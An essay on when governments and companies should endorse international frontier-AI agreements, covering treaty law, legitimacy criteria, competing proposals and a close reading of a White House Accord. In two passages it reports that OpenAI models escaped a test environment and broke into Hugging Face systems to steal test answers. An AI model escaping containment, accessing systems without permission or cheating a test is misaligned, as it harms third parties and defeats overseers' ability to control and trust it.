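# When companies and states should endorse international agreements on frontier AI

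## What it means to endorse an international AI agreement

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, people in most countries can use them, and no government can control all of them from within its own borders. So since 2023, governments have tried to agree with one another and with the companies on how to keep frontier AI safe. The resulting texts have similar titles but differ greatly in force. Four came out in the last months of 2026: the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, and the Dumfries House Principles on AI.

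To endorse an international AI agreement is to support it through a public act. A foreign ministry can do this by welcoming a text in a press release, and a state can do it by ratifying a treaty, but these acts have almost nothing in common legally. Anyone deciding whether to endorse an agreement therefore first needs to find out what kind of text it is and which act its sponsors want.

### Treaties, political declarations and company commitments

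A treaty creates duties under international law for those who join it. The standard definition is in Article 2 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969, which the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office published in 1980. It defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that international law governs, "whatever its particular designation". The same text can therefore have different titles without any change in its legal status. The French presidency launched one text as the Paris Call, and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs has it on the Dutch government's website as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Whether a text is a treaty depends on whether the states meant to bind themselves, and the closing clauses are usually the best evidence of that. The Framework Convention on AI, a treaty from the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation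 of 46 states, separate from the European Union), has clauses on ratification and on the date when it takes effect, while the Paris Call ends with a list of names.

States and some international organisations can become parties to a treaty. The Vienna rules cover treaties between states, but under Article 3 they still apply between those states when another body joins the same agreement. This applies to the Framework Convention, in which the European Union takes part alongside individual countries. Companies cannot become parties. The Council of Europe (2026), the organisation behind the Convention, announced that Microsoft had signed a cooperation agreement with it on AI and human rights, but this made Microsoft a partner of the organisation and gave it no obligations under the treaty.

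A political declaration is a text that governments, sometimes with companies, sign without creating legal duties. Its sponsors decide who may sign. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders as signatories, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland. All except the president of the European Commission are heads of state, heads of government or foreign ministers, who under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention can perform every act needed to conclude a treaty without producing further authorisation. They therefore had the authority to bind their countries, but they did not set out to make a treaty. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, the Call creates no UN agency and no compulsory testing regime.

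Company commitments are promises that firms make about their own conduct, often at a government's invitation. The best known are the frontier AI safety commitments that developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Paris Call mixes the two forms. Nine governments and nine companies signed it, and some passages are for policymakers while others are for developers.

It is harder to say whether companies have endorsed the Dumfries House Principles. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) describes them as a voluntary set of ten, and the launch text in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) states that they do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Accounts of the launch name participants but no signatories, so whether a participating company has endorsed the principles depends on what its people say about them. Khaleej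 Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called them an important contribution to the global debate, which is a very mild endorsement.

Governments have practical reasons to prefer non-binding texts. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a summary of research on governing technology across borders, notes that states can adopt them faster, that they leave more room for business and civil society, and that they attract more participants because non-compliance carries no built-in penalty. UNESCO's non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI applies to all 194 of its member states, while the binding Framework Convention had 21 signatories two years after it opened.

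### Signature, ratification, accession and reservation

Under Article 11 of the Vienna Convention, a state can consent to be bound by a treaty through signature, an exchange of documents, ratification, acceptance, approval, accession or any other agreed means. The text of each treaty determines which of these it requires.

Under Article 12, signature alone binds a state only if the treaty gives signature that effect, the negotiating states otherwise agreed that it should, or the state made clear that it intended to be bound this way. Signatories to the Framework Convention, however, must still ratify, accept or approve it, as LexBlog explains. Signing a treaty of this type is mainly a statement of support, but under Article 18, a state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend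 to become a party.

The United Kingdom signed the Framework Convention on 5 September 2024 but had not ratified it by late October 2026. It does not have to submit reports under the treaty or change its laws, but it must avoid actions that would defeat the treaty's purpose of keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This duty is weak, since few ordinary policies would defeat that purpose and a government can end the duty by announcing that it will not join. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis of the Convention's slow progress, places signature somewhere between full legal commitment and a political gesture made for show, which seems right, though signature seems rather closer to the gesture.

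By ratifying a treaty, a state confirms to the others that it consents to be bound. Under Article 16, ratification normally takes effect when the state deposits a formal document with whoever keeps the treaty. People also use the word for the domestic procedure that comes first, which causes most of the delay. The European Parliament approved the Framework Convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, but the Council of the EU still had to give final approval. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* dates the European Union's ratification to 15 May 2026. The American Society of International Law notes that the United States and the United Kingdom would both have to take the treaty to their legislatures.

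Even a ratified treaty binds nobody until it enters into force. The Framework Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and on 23 October 2026 it had one, the European Union's. (The Council of Europe lists the Union as a party, but in the Vienna vocabulary a party is a state for which the treaty is already in force.) According to LexBlog, the Convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if four more states had ratified on 24 October, it would not have entered into force until 1 February 2027. In December 2026, the Convention, which is the only treaty on the list below designed to be binding, therefore does not yet bind anyone, and its monitoring body, a conference of the parties, cannot start work.

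A state can join a treaty by accession after others have finished negotiating it. Article 15 allows accession if the treaty provides for it, if the negotiating states agreed to it, or if all the parties agree later. Accession binds the state as ratification does, but requires no earlier signature. LexBlog reports that any state may join the Framework Convention if the signatories unanimously approve.

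A reservation is a statement, made when signing, ratifying or acceding to a treaty, by which a state excludes or changes the legal effect of part of the treaty for itself. Under Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty may forbid reservations or permit only specified ones, and no state may make a reservation that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other states can object, but Article 20 treats a state as having accepted a reservation if it does not object within twelve months of being notified or by the date it consents to the treaty, whichever is later. Under Article 17, a state that makes no reservation can consent to part of a treaty only if the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree.

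Some treaties offer states a choice, and a state has to make clear which option it is taking. Under the Framework Convention, a party may apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly to private companies, or it may take other suitable measures to deal with the risks they create. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply them directly, while Ukraine chose other measures. The Dutch Treaty Database lists such declarations next to reservations, and the two are easy to confuse, but a state that makes this kind of declaration is using an option the treaty already contains.

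None of this applies to a political declaration. A government that signs one and then acts against it has broken no treaty obligation, and Article 18 does not restrict what it does after signing. It can join without a parliamentary vote and leave without giving notice. It can also publish an objection to a paragraph, but neither the objection nor the paragraph has legal effect.

### What an endorsement does outside the law

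The most obvious effect of endorsing a declaration is that the signatory has made a public promise. The governments and companies behind the Paris Call, for example, agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations of frontier models in a standard format. A developer that signed and then published nothing would not be breaking a treaty, but journalists, rivals and its own staff could criticize it for breaking its promise, and how much the promise matters depends on whether they do.

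Signatories can also benefit right away. Portfolio's article draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the Framework Convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it works mostly as a signal. Governments that signed can say they support the first binding treaty on AI, and its wording is broad enough that signing alone doesn't force them to make quick changes at home. If Jimoh is right, the political effects of endorsement matter for treaties as well as declarations, at least in the years before a treaty enters into force.

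Endorsements are often aimed at a domestic audience, and the account given at home can differ from the text. The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, took the United Arab Emirates' signature of the San Francisco Declaration as a reminder that tech companies and markets cannot be left alone to develop AI. But the declaration is mostly about protecting AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes a framework to guard them against theft, smuggling, attacks on infrastructure and economic coercion.

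Other governments treat both signatures and refusals as signals, though refusals are harder to interpret. In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British summit but stayed out of a US-led declaration on military AI that 45 countries joined. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told the South China Morning Post that Beijing probably supported many of the proposals but had little enthusiasm for joining an American effort (*US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*). A refusal may therefore reflect a government's view of the sponsor more than its view of the content. Attendance at a meeting is even weaker evidence of a government's position. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting that produced the Paris Call, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026),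 but the United States is not on the list of signatories.

Endorsements also add authority to the text. This is part of what people mean when they say that a signature lends legitimacy, meaning the right to make rules or a widespread belief in that right. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, called China's signature at Bletchley a "big success" and vitally important to being serious about the agenda, though the declaration's wording would have been the same without it. Authority can pass from one text to the next. The Paris Call cites the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control as groundwork. Britain and France were not among the Call for Control's signatories at its launch, but seven weeks later both signed the Paris Call, which builds on it.

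### The main agreements, 2023 to 2026

The table gives each agreement's type, supporters and legal status in December 2026. The figures for Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi are the commonly reported launch counts and are less reliable than the others, which come from published lists or the press reports named here. The count for the Paris summit statement of February 2025 comes from Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the statement, and neither did the leaders of the technology industry, according to tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission as supporters of the Call for Control at its launch, and more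 joined within a day.

| Agreement | Date | Type | Supporters | Binding in law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Political declaration | 28 states and the European Union | No |
| Seoul company commitments | May 2024 | Company commitments | 16 companies at launch | No |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Open for signature since 5 September 2024 | Treaty | 20 states and the European Union signed; only the Union had ratified by 23 October 2026 (Dutch Treaty Database) | Yes, for those that ratify, once in force; not yet in force |
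| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Political declaration | 61 states (Aktuálně.cz) | No |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Political declaration | 88 states and international organisations | No |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | Political declaration | Leaders of 20 states and the European Commission at launch; 21 states a day later (Stanciuc) | No |
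| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Political declaration with company commitments | 9 states and 9 companies (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs) | No |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | Political declaration | 10 states (VOA) | No legal duties reported |
| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | Voluntary principles | Participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and others (Infobae) | No |

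These signatory counts do not all measure the same thing. The European Union's signature on the Framework Convention counts as one, but the Union has declared that the treaty will apply wherever the EU treaties do, which covers 27 countries. The count of ten for the San Francisco Declaration excludes Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission, which *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reported were expected to sign a week later.

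A "yes" in the last column also does not mean that a text requires much. The Framework Convention is binding, but Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, judged that exemptions, including one for most private-sector activity, will probably limit what it achieves.

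## Where the criteria come from

Every agreement listed above has weaknesses, so a foreign ministry that waited for a flawless one would never endorse anything. Ministries need a standard that excludes empty agreements without requiring flawless ones.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard of this kind for trade and security bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council. They asked when such bodies have the right to make rules, which is legitimacy in the normative sense, and offered their answer as provisional.

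### Why an imperfect agreement can deserve support

Buchanan and Keohane start from a coordination problem. States may agree that they need an institution to regulate trade, and that any of several designs would be better than nothing, yet each will prefer a different design. If they all hold out for their favourite, they get no institution. Judgments of legitimacy let people with different interests and moral views support the same institution, but only if they stop insisting that it be the best possible one or fully just.

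The criteria don't insist on justice because people disagree about what it requires, so the demand would block joint support. Even if everyone agreed, they would need working institutions to make progress towards justice, and withholding support until those institutions were just would obstruct that progress. Critics of a legitimate but flawed institution should try to reform it before they consider abandoning it.

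Frontier AI poses much the same problem. Many governments want common rules for testing dangerous models but disagree about who should write the rules and how strict they should be. This doesn't justify an agreement that achieves nothing, because nobody benefits from coordinating on it. Buchanan and Keohane also distinguish legitimacy from self-interest, since an agreement can serve one country's interests well and still have no claim to anyone else's support.

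### Why neither state consent nor global democracy will do

Buchanan and Keohane reject the simplest test of an institution's legitimacy, which is whether states agreed to it through the proper legal procedure. Many governments are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' rights, and a government that lacks legitimacy cannot confer it on an institution. Requiring every state's consent might protect weak states from strong ones, but it would also give tyrannies a veto. Weak states are in any case the majority in most multilateral bodies, and they generally have more to fear from what powerful states do outside those bodies.

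Counting only the consent of democracies is more plausible but still not enough. A weak democracy has little choice but to join the WTO, so its consent is not fully voluntary. Officials make many decisions that voters never authorised, and decisions made by an international body are even further removed from voters. Democracies also answer to their own voters and tend to neglect everyone else. The governments behind the Paris Call are in this position, since a dangerous model that passed their tests could also harm people in other countries. Buchanan and Keohane therefore presume that a legitimate institution has the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, but they also require more.

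Buchanan and Keohane think the opposite extreme, giving everyone in the world an equal say, is out of reach. No global political structure could support it, and a federation of existing states would include the undemocratic ones. No worldwide public regularly discusses common problems, and a democracy worth having also needs a free press, an active civil society and checks on officials. The lack of a worldwide vote is therefore no objection to an AI agreement.

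### The standard step by step

Besides democratic consent, Buchanan and Keohane set three substantive criteria: minimal moral acceptability, comparative benefit and institutional integrity.

Minimal moral acceptability means that an institution does not persist in serious injustice, above all the violation of human rights. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) deliberately sets this bar low, counting only the least controversial rights, such as physical security, liberty and subsistence. An agreement under which governments pooled AI surveillance tools to find and jail dissidents would fail, even if it worked well. The paper also warns against "duty dumping", which means assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the means to fulfil it. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips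 to give countries basic computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That may well be a good idea, but anyone who called a declaration on model testing illegitimate because it didn't fund chips would first have to show that its signatories had a duty to provide them.

Comparative benefit means that the institution provides something people could not get otherwise. A rival arrangement counts against it only if the rival would bring significantly greater benefits, is feasible, meets the same moral minimum and could be reached without excessive burdens. Someone who rejects the Call for Control of September 2026 because a treaty with inspectors would do far more would have to show that governments could have agreed on such a treaty. The day after the Call's launch, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United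 States would have no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, as reported in Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). That ruled out a treaty that included the United States, but one without it might have been feasible, and the critic could still argue for that.

Institutional integrity is the match between what an institution claims to do and what it does. Buchanan and Keohane's main example of its failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, but they thought the most damning charge was that the UN's own overseers ignored the accountability procedures. The equivalent in AI would be a group of developers that promised to publish their test results but published only the favorable ones.

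An institution has a stronger claim to support the more of the three criteria it satisfies and the more fully it satisfies them, but it does not strictly have to satisfy all three. For example, an institution that lacked integrity might still deserve support if it protected basic rights and every alternative were worse.

Outsiders can rarely see whether an institution meets these criteria, so Buchanan and Keohane add requirements on information and outside scrutiny. For AI, these requirements seem to me the most useful part of the standard.

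"The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) divides accountability into standards, information about whether someone has met them, and the ability to penalize someone who has not. An arrangement can have all three and still serve the wrong people. The paper gives the example of the World Bank, which has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. Outsiders must therefore also be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including who gets to judge and whose interests the judges represent.

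Publishing documents is not enough. People must be able to get the information at reasonable cost and understand it, and it must reach those who are supposed to judge the institution, who need a reason to use it. Organisations whose interests differ from the institution's must check the information and pass it on. Buchanan and Keohane expect civil society to do most of the monitoring and legislatures to impose most of the sanctions. They accept that negotiators with an audience may act tougher and make a breakdown more likely, but they still want a very strong presumption in favour of openness.

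A ministry can use one of their inferences right away. If an institution persistently withholds what outsiders need to evaluate it, the outsiders may presume that it is illegitimate without proving what it has to hide. A used-car buyer can likewise reasonably assume that something is wrong if the seller won't let a mechanic look at the car.

The standard needs some adjustment to fit AI agreements. Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies that issue rules and attach consequences to breaking them, and a political declaration contains no claim to a right to do either. Keohane himself later adapted the standard to situations with neither strong government nor genuine democratic publics, so adapting it here is not far-fetched. A bigger difficulty is that an agreement a few weeks old has no record from which to judge its integrity, so a ministry has to look at what the signatories promised and whether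 outsiders will be able to tell if they kept their word.

### Input, throughput and output legitimacy

Scholars of the European Union sort the same concerns by stage. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how efficiently and openly officials run the process in between, whether they answer for it and whether they consult people.

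At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of promoting a race without ethical boundaries while bypassing the UN and its scientific panel on AI. His complaint was about input. An agreement that those companies wrote by themselves would have an input problem even if every clause were sensible.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the two presidents agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side explained how this would work. Although both men command the forces in question, outsiders have no way to tell whether they are keeping the promise.

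The obvious measure of output legitimacy is whether dangerous incidents become rarer. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an internal test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. An agreement on secure testing would gain output legitimacy if it prevented another such breach.

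Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that throughput legitimacy is indispensable but cannot replace input or output legitimacy. This matters for AI declarations because throughput is probably the easiest of the three to supply. A host government can put drafts online and hold a consultation without giving anyone a vote or making any model safer. Critics call it ethics washing when companies or governments use such exercises to avoid binding rules.

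### Who has proposed conditions for AI agreements

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General, put inclusion first. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), its members pointed out that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. Their recommendations included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund for countries with little AI capacity. They did not recommend an agency with powers of verification and enforcement, but thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious. The General Assembly established the panel and an annual dialogue in August 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026).

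In *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) summarised a Geneva meeting organised by the UN's telecommunications agency. Their ten points include participation by all countries, transparency about how developers build and evaluate AI systems, and common audit protocols. They want governance to move beyond high-level declarations, but they don't specify who must act or by when, as might be expected in a summary of discussions among people from around 170 countries.

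The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), from the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, makes much tougher demands. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, which are prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The call gives examples, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons or deploying systems that can replicate themselves without human authorisation, but leaves the list to scientists and diplomats. It calls for any treaty to include clear prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent oversight body. National regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations, while an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check compliance.

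As of early December 2026, no government appears to have announced such an agreement. The deadline was always ambitious. The signatories wanted red lines in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of the year, but the organisers' own plan had governments only starting the process by then, through a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. The organisers report that participants in all their workshops identified the same six areas of risk, including loss of control and offensive cyber capabilities. That is some progress, but agreeing on where to draw the lines is harder.

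Official texts go less far. The leaders behind the Call for Control want mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. But they asked UN members only to "explore" an institution that could enable verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The French presidency's announcement of the Paris Call included no implementation timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews noted in *International security of the AI* (2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. If they do, something resembling the Red Lines agreement could exist by late 2027.

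More than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies made a narrower request in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of building better ones. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The experts she cites say a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. An agreement to slow down would therefore have to cover all the leading companies at once, and a neutral party would have to verify it.

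OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, but it is not the settled view of the industry. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces a rough count that puts the signatories at about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though they included many senior people. The signatories also disagree. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down", while a colleague who signed said he was not in favour of stopping.

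Mowshowitz thinks the wording was deliberately ambiguous and was right to be, because people with different views of the danger could all sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thinks the wording conceded too much. He complains that "emerging risks" could mean either today's models breaking out of test environments or future ones replacing humanity. Anyone drafting a declaration faces the same choice, since clearer wording usually means fewer signatures.

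Others have proposed conditions of their own:

- Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety want countries to have access to global markets only if an international audit finds that their rules meet global standards, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*.
- More than 50,000 people signed a 2025 open letter for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in", as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* recounts.
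- The lawmakers behind three US state laws on frontier AI asked the companies to coordinate their pace among themselves, in a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026).

The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Central demand | Who should take part | Checking and enforcement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Governing AI for Humanity*, September 2024 | Scientific panel, policy dialogue, help with capacity | All UN member states | No agency with enforcement powers for now | None for an agreement |
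| AI Governance Dialogue co-chairs, July 2025 (Al Mesmar and Bouverot) | Practical rules and standards | All countries, with companies, academia and civil society | Audit protocols and risk assessments, no penalties | None |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours | Governments, possibly starting with a willing group | Independent verification and national penalties | End of 2026 |
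| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 (Nolan) | Tools for slowing development if necessary | US government in an international effort | Left open | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 (Asianet Newsable) | Mandatory testing before deployment, shared incident reports | Companies, governments and UN member states | Independent evaluators, possibly a new institution | None reported |
| Guterres in Barbados, November 2026 (Xinhua) | Multilateral framework for managing risks | UN member states | Independent oversight | November 2027 |

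### Where the lists agree and conflict

Governments, campaigners and the UN Secretary-General agree most clearly that someone other than the developer should evaluate powerful models. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has also called for independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). There is much less agreement on what should happen to a company or country that fails the evaluation. Of these proposals, only the Red Lines call and the scientists' statement attach serious consequences to failure.

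The sharpest conflict is between speed and inclusion. Al Mesmar and Bouverot want everyone affected by the rules to help shape them. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with, and the US state lawmakers would start with the companies alone. Guterres wants both speed and inclusion. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) describes the framework he wants as globally inclusive, which would make it difficult to negotiate in twelve months.

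The argument for starting with a small group of states is that few countries host the leading developers and that a universal negotiation may not finish before the next dangerous advance in AI. But a small group of powerful states may well ignore everyone else's interests, as Buchanan and Keohane warned that democracies might.

Middle powers could also start an agreement without the largest powers. The Red Lines organisers point to the Mine Ban Treaty, which middle powers and civil society achieved although the largest military powers refused to join. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because a country can clear its own territory of landmines whatever others do, but banning a dangerous AI model doesn't protect it from one that a company builds elsewhere. Restricting market access, as the scientists propose, might give a group of middle powers some leverage if their combined market were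 large enough.

Speed should usually take priority over inclusion in deciding who negotiates, because a small group can draft rules for testing in a few months. But that urgency doesn't justify stopping others from joining later or seeing the results, so inclusion should usually take priority in those decisions.

### The four tests

These sources suggest four tests for an agreement on frontier AI. The test of text is whether it commits identifiable signatories to something specific enough for an outsider to verify. Without such a commitment, nobody could judge the agreement's integrity. The test of participation is whether the people and countries it affects had a say in it, and whether those left out can join. This test draws on input legitimacy and on Buchanan and Keohane's worry about people whom democracies neglect.

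An agreement is transparent if outsiders can get and use the information they need to evaluate it and its signatories. It provides accountability if someone can demand an explanation from a signatory, judge that explanation and impose a consequence. An agreement can meet one criterion without meeting the other. For example, a company might publish every evaluation it runs but face no consequences for a bad result, or it might answer to a regulator that tells the public nothing.

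Minimal moral acceptability remains a strict requirement, and an agreement that fails it does not deserve support, whatever its other merits. Comparative benefit informs all four tests, because a failure matters only relative to what would happen otherwise. A vague promise to report incidents may be worth endorsing if the alternative is no reporting at all. It is worth much less if endorsing it would let governments drop nearly finished negotiations on a mandatory system.

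## What the text commits its signatories to do

Press reports are a poor guide to what an agreement commits its signatories to do, because journalists often make its promises sound firmer than they are. Anyone considering endorsing an agreement needs to read the document itself, clause by clause.

### Five questions for each clause

The same five questions work for every clause:

1. Who must act?
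2. What must they do?
3. By when?
4. How could an outsider tell whether they had done it?
5. Which qualifiers release them?

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal for US federal rules from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a good example of clear commitments. It would require "covered developers" to tell the federal government every quarter how far they had automated their own AI research, and to report any material change within four business days. Officials could check these disclosures, which centre on auditable metrics, but journalists could not, because the disclosures would be confidential. A company might avoid these duties depending on how "covered" and "material" are defined. If each company could decide for itself which changes were material, the four-day deadline would have little effect.

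Other qualifiers are more familiar, such as "where appropriate", "as far as possible" and "in accordance with national law". They can be legitimate. The Paris Call's signatories agreed to publish only the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations, and a working recipe for a nerve agent should stay unpublished. A qualifier's effect depends on who decides whether it applies. If a signatory decides alone and never has to give reasons, it can release itself from the clause whenever it likes.

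It also helps to notice which parts of a text are precise. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviews a framework that OpenAI proposed to US policymakers. The framework covered preemption, meaning federal law overriding state law, in far more detail than how to measure a model's capabilities, where to set the thresholds or who would do the assessing, even though the rest of the framework depended on those three things. Some of this imbalance was unavoidable, because a company can't create public testing institutions by itself, but someone reading only the precise passages would have thought the framework settled much more than it did.

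### Ranking the verbs

The verb is usually the quickest clue to how much a clause requires. The table shows one possible promise, to publish the results of safety tests, in progressively weaker wording.

| Verb | Example | What the signatory has said |
|---|---|---|
| Shall | Developers shall publish their test results | In a treaty, that it has a legal duty to publish |
| Will | Developers will publish their test results | That it is going to publish |
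| Commit to | Developers commit to publishing their test results | That it promises to publish |
| Should | Developers should publish their test results | That publishing is right, though it hasn't said it will |
| Recognise | Developers recognise the importance of publishing | That publishing matters |
| Believe | Developers believe that publishing builds trust | That it holds an opinion |

The ranking measures how clearly a signatory would break its word by doing nothing. A developer that says it "will publish" and then doesn't has broken a promise, but one that "recognises the importance of publishing" can publish nothing without contradicting itself. The verb does not determine whether a text is legally binding, though drafters of non-binding texts usually write "will" rather than "shall" so that nobody mistakes their text for a treaty.

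"Will" and "commit to" are similar in strength, and which is stronger depends on the words that follow. "Commit to publishing" is about as strong as "will publish", but "commit to working towards greater openness" is much weaker than either. The rest of the clause can weaken any verb. A developer that "will consider publishing" has promised only to think about it, and UN members that accepted the Call for Control's invitation to "explore" a new institution could do so in a single meeting.

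### The White House Accord, clause by clause

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The Accord is a national text, but it is good practice for reading international declarations because it fits on one page and most of the companies that signed it had also made the Seoul commitments.

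The core of the text is four "layers of controls and audits", followed by a promise to hold meetings. The table quotes the text as The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces it.

| Clause | What the company would do | What an outsider could check | Loose wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking | Very little, until something goes wrong | "robust", "areas like", "unintended ways" |
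| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team exists, if the company says so | "as intended" |
| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Whether the company has named an auditor | "independent", "as intended" |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems | Whether the committee exists and who sits on it | "independent" |
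| Meetings | Meet the other companies to set standards and best practices | Whether they meet and whether any standards appear | "regularly" |

The Accord introduces the four layers with the words "we believe each company should implement". *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an essay reposted by Homeland Security News Wire, argues that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a serious agreement, because nobody could ever show that a statement using them was false. The firmest verb, "will", appears only near the end, where the companies say that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

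The Accord is slightly stronger than its "should" clauses suggest. Its last sentence calls the controls and audits critical to a safe future and adds that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That makes the four layers a commitment, at least for the six companies that signed. The sentence is easy to miss, which is a good reason to read to the end before judging any single clause. Some journalists overstated the commitment. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reported that, according to the text, the companies "will implement safeguards", which is firmer than anything the Accord says about safeguards.

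The Accord is weaker on what the companies have committed to do. It calls for technology that "behaves as intended", and for the internal team and the outside auditor to check that the controls are "operating as intended". This makes the company's own intentions the standard. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls worked as designed even if the design was far too weak. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, made a similar complaint, saying that the Accord lets companies "define what counts as safety".

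The passage on hacking comes closest to a commitment an outsider could test. The controls are supposed to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". If a signatory's model broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, everyone could see that the controls had failed. The signatory's intentions still matter, though, because a break-in it wanted would not count as a failure.

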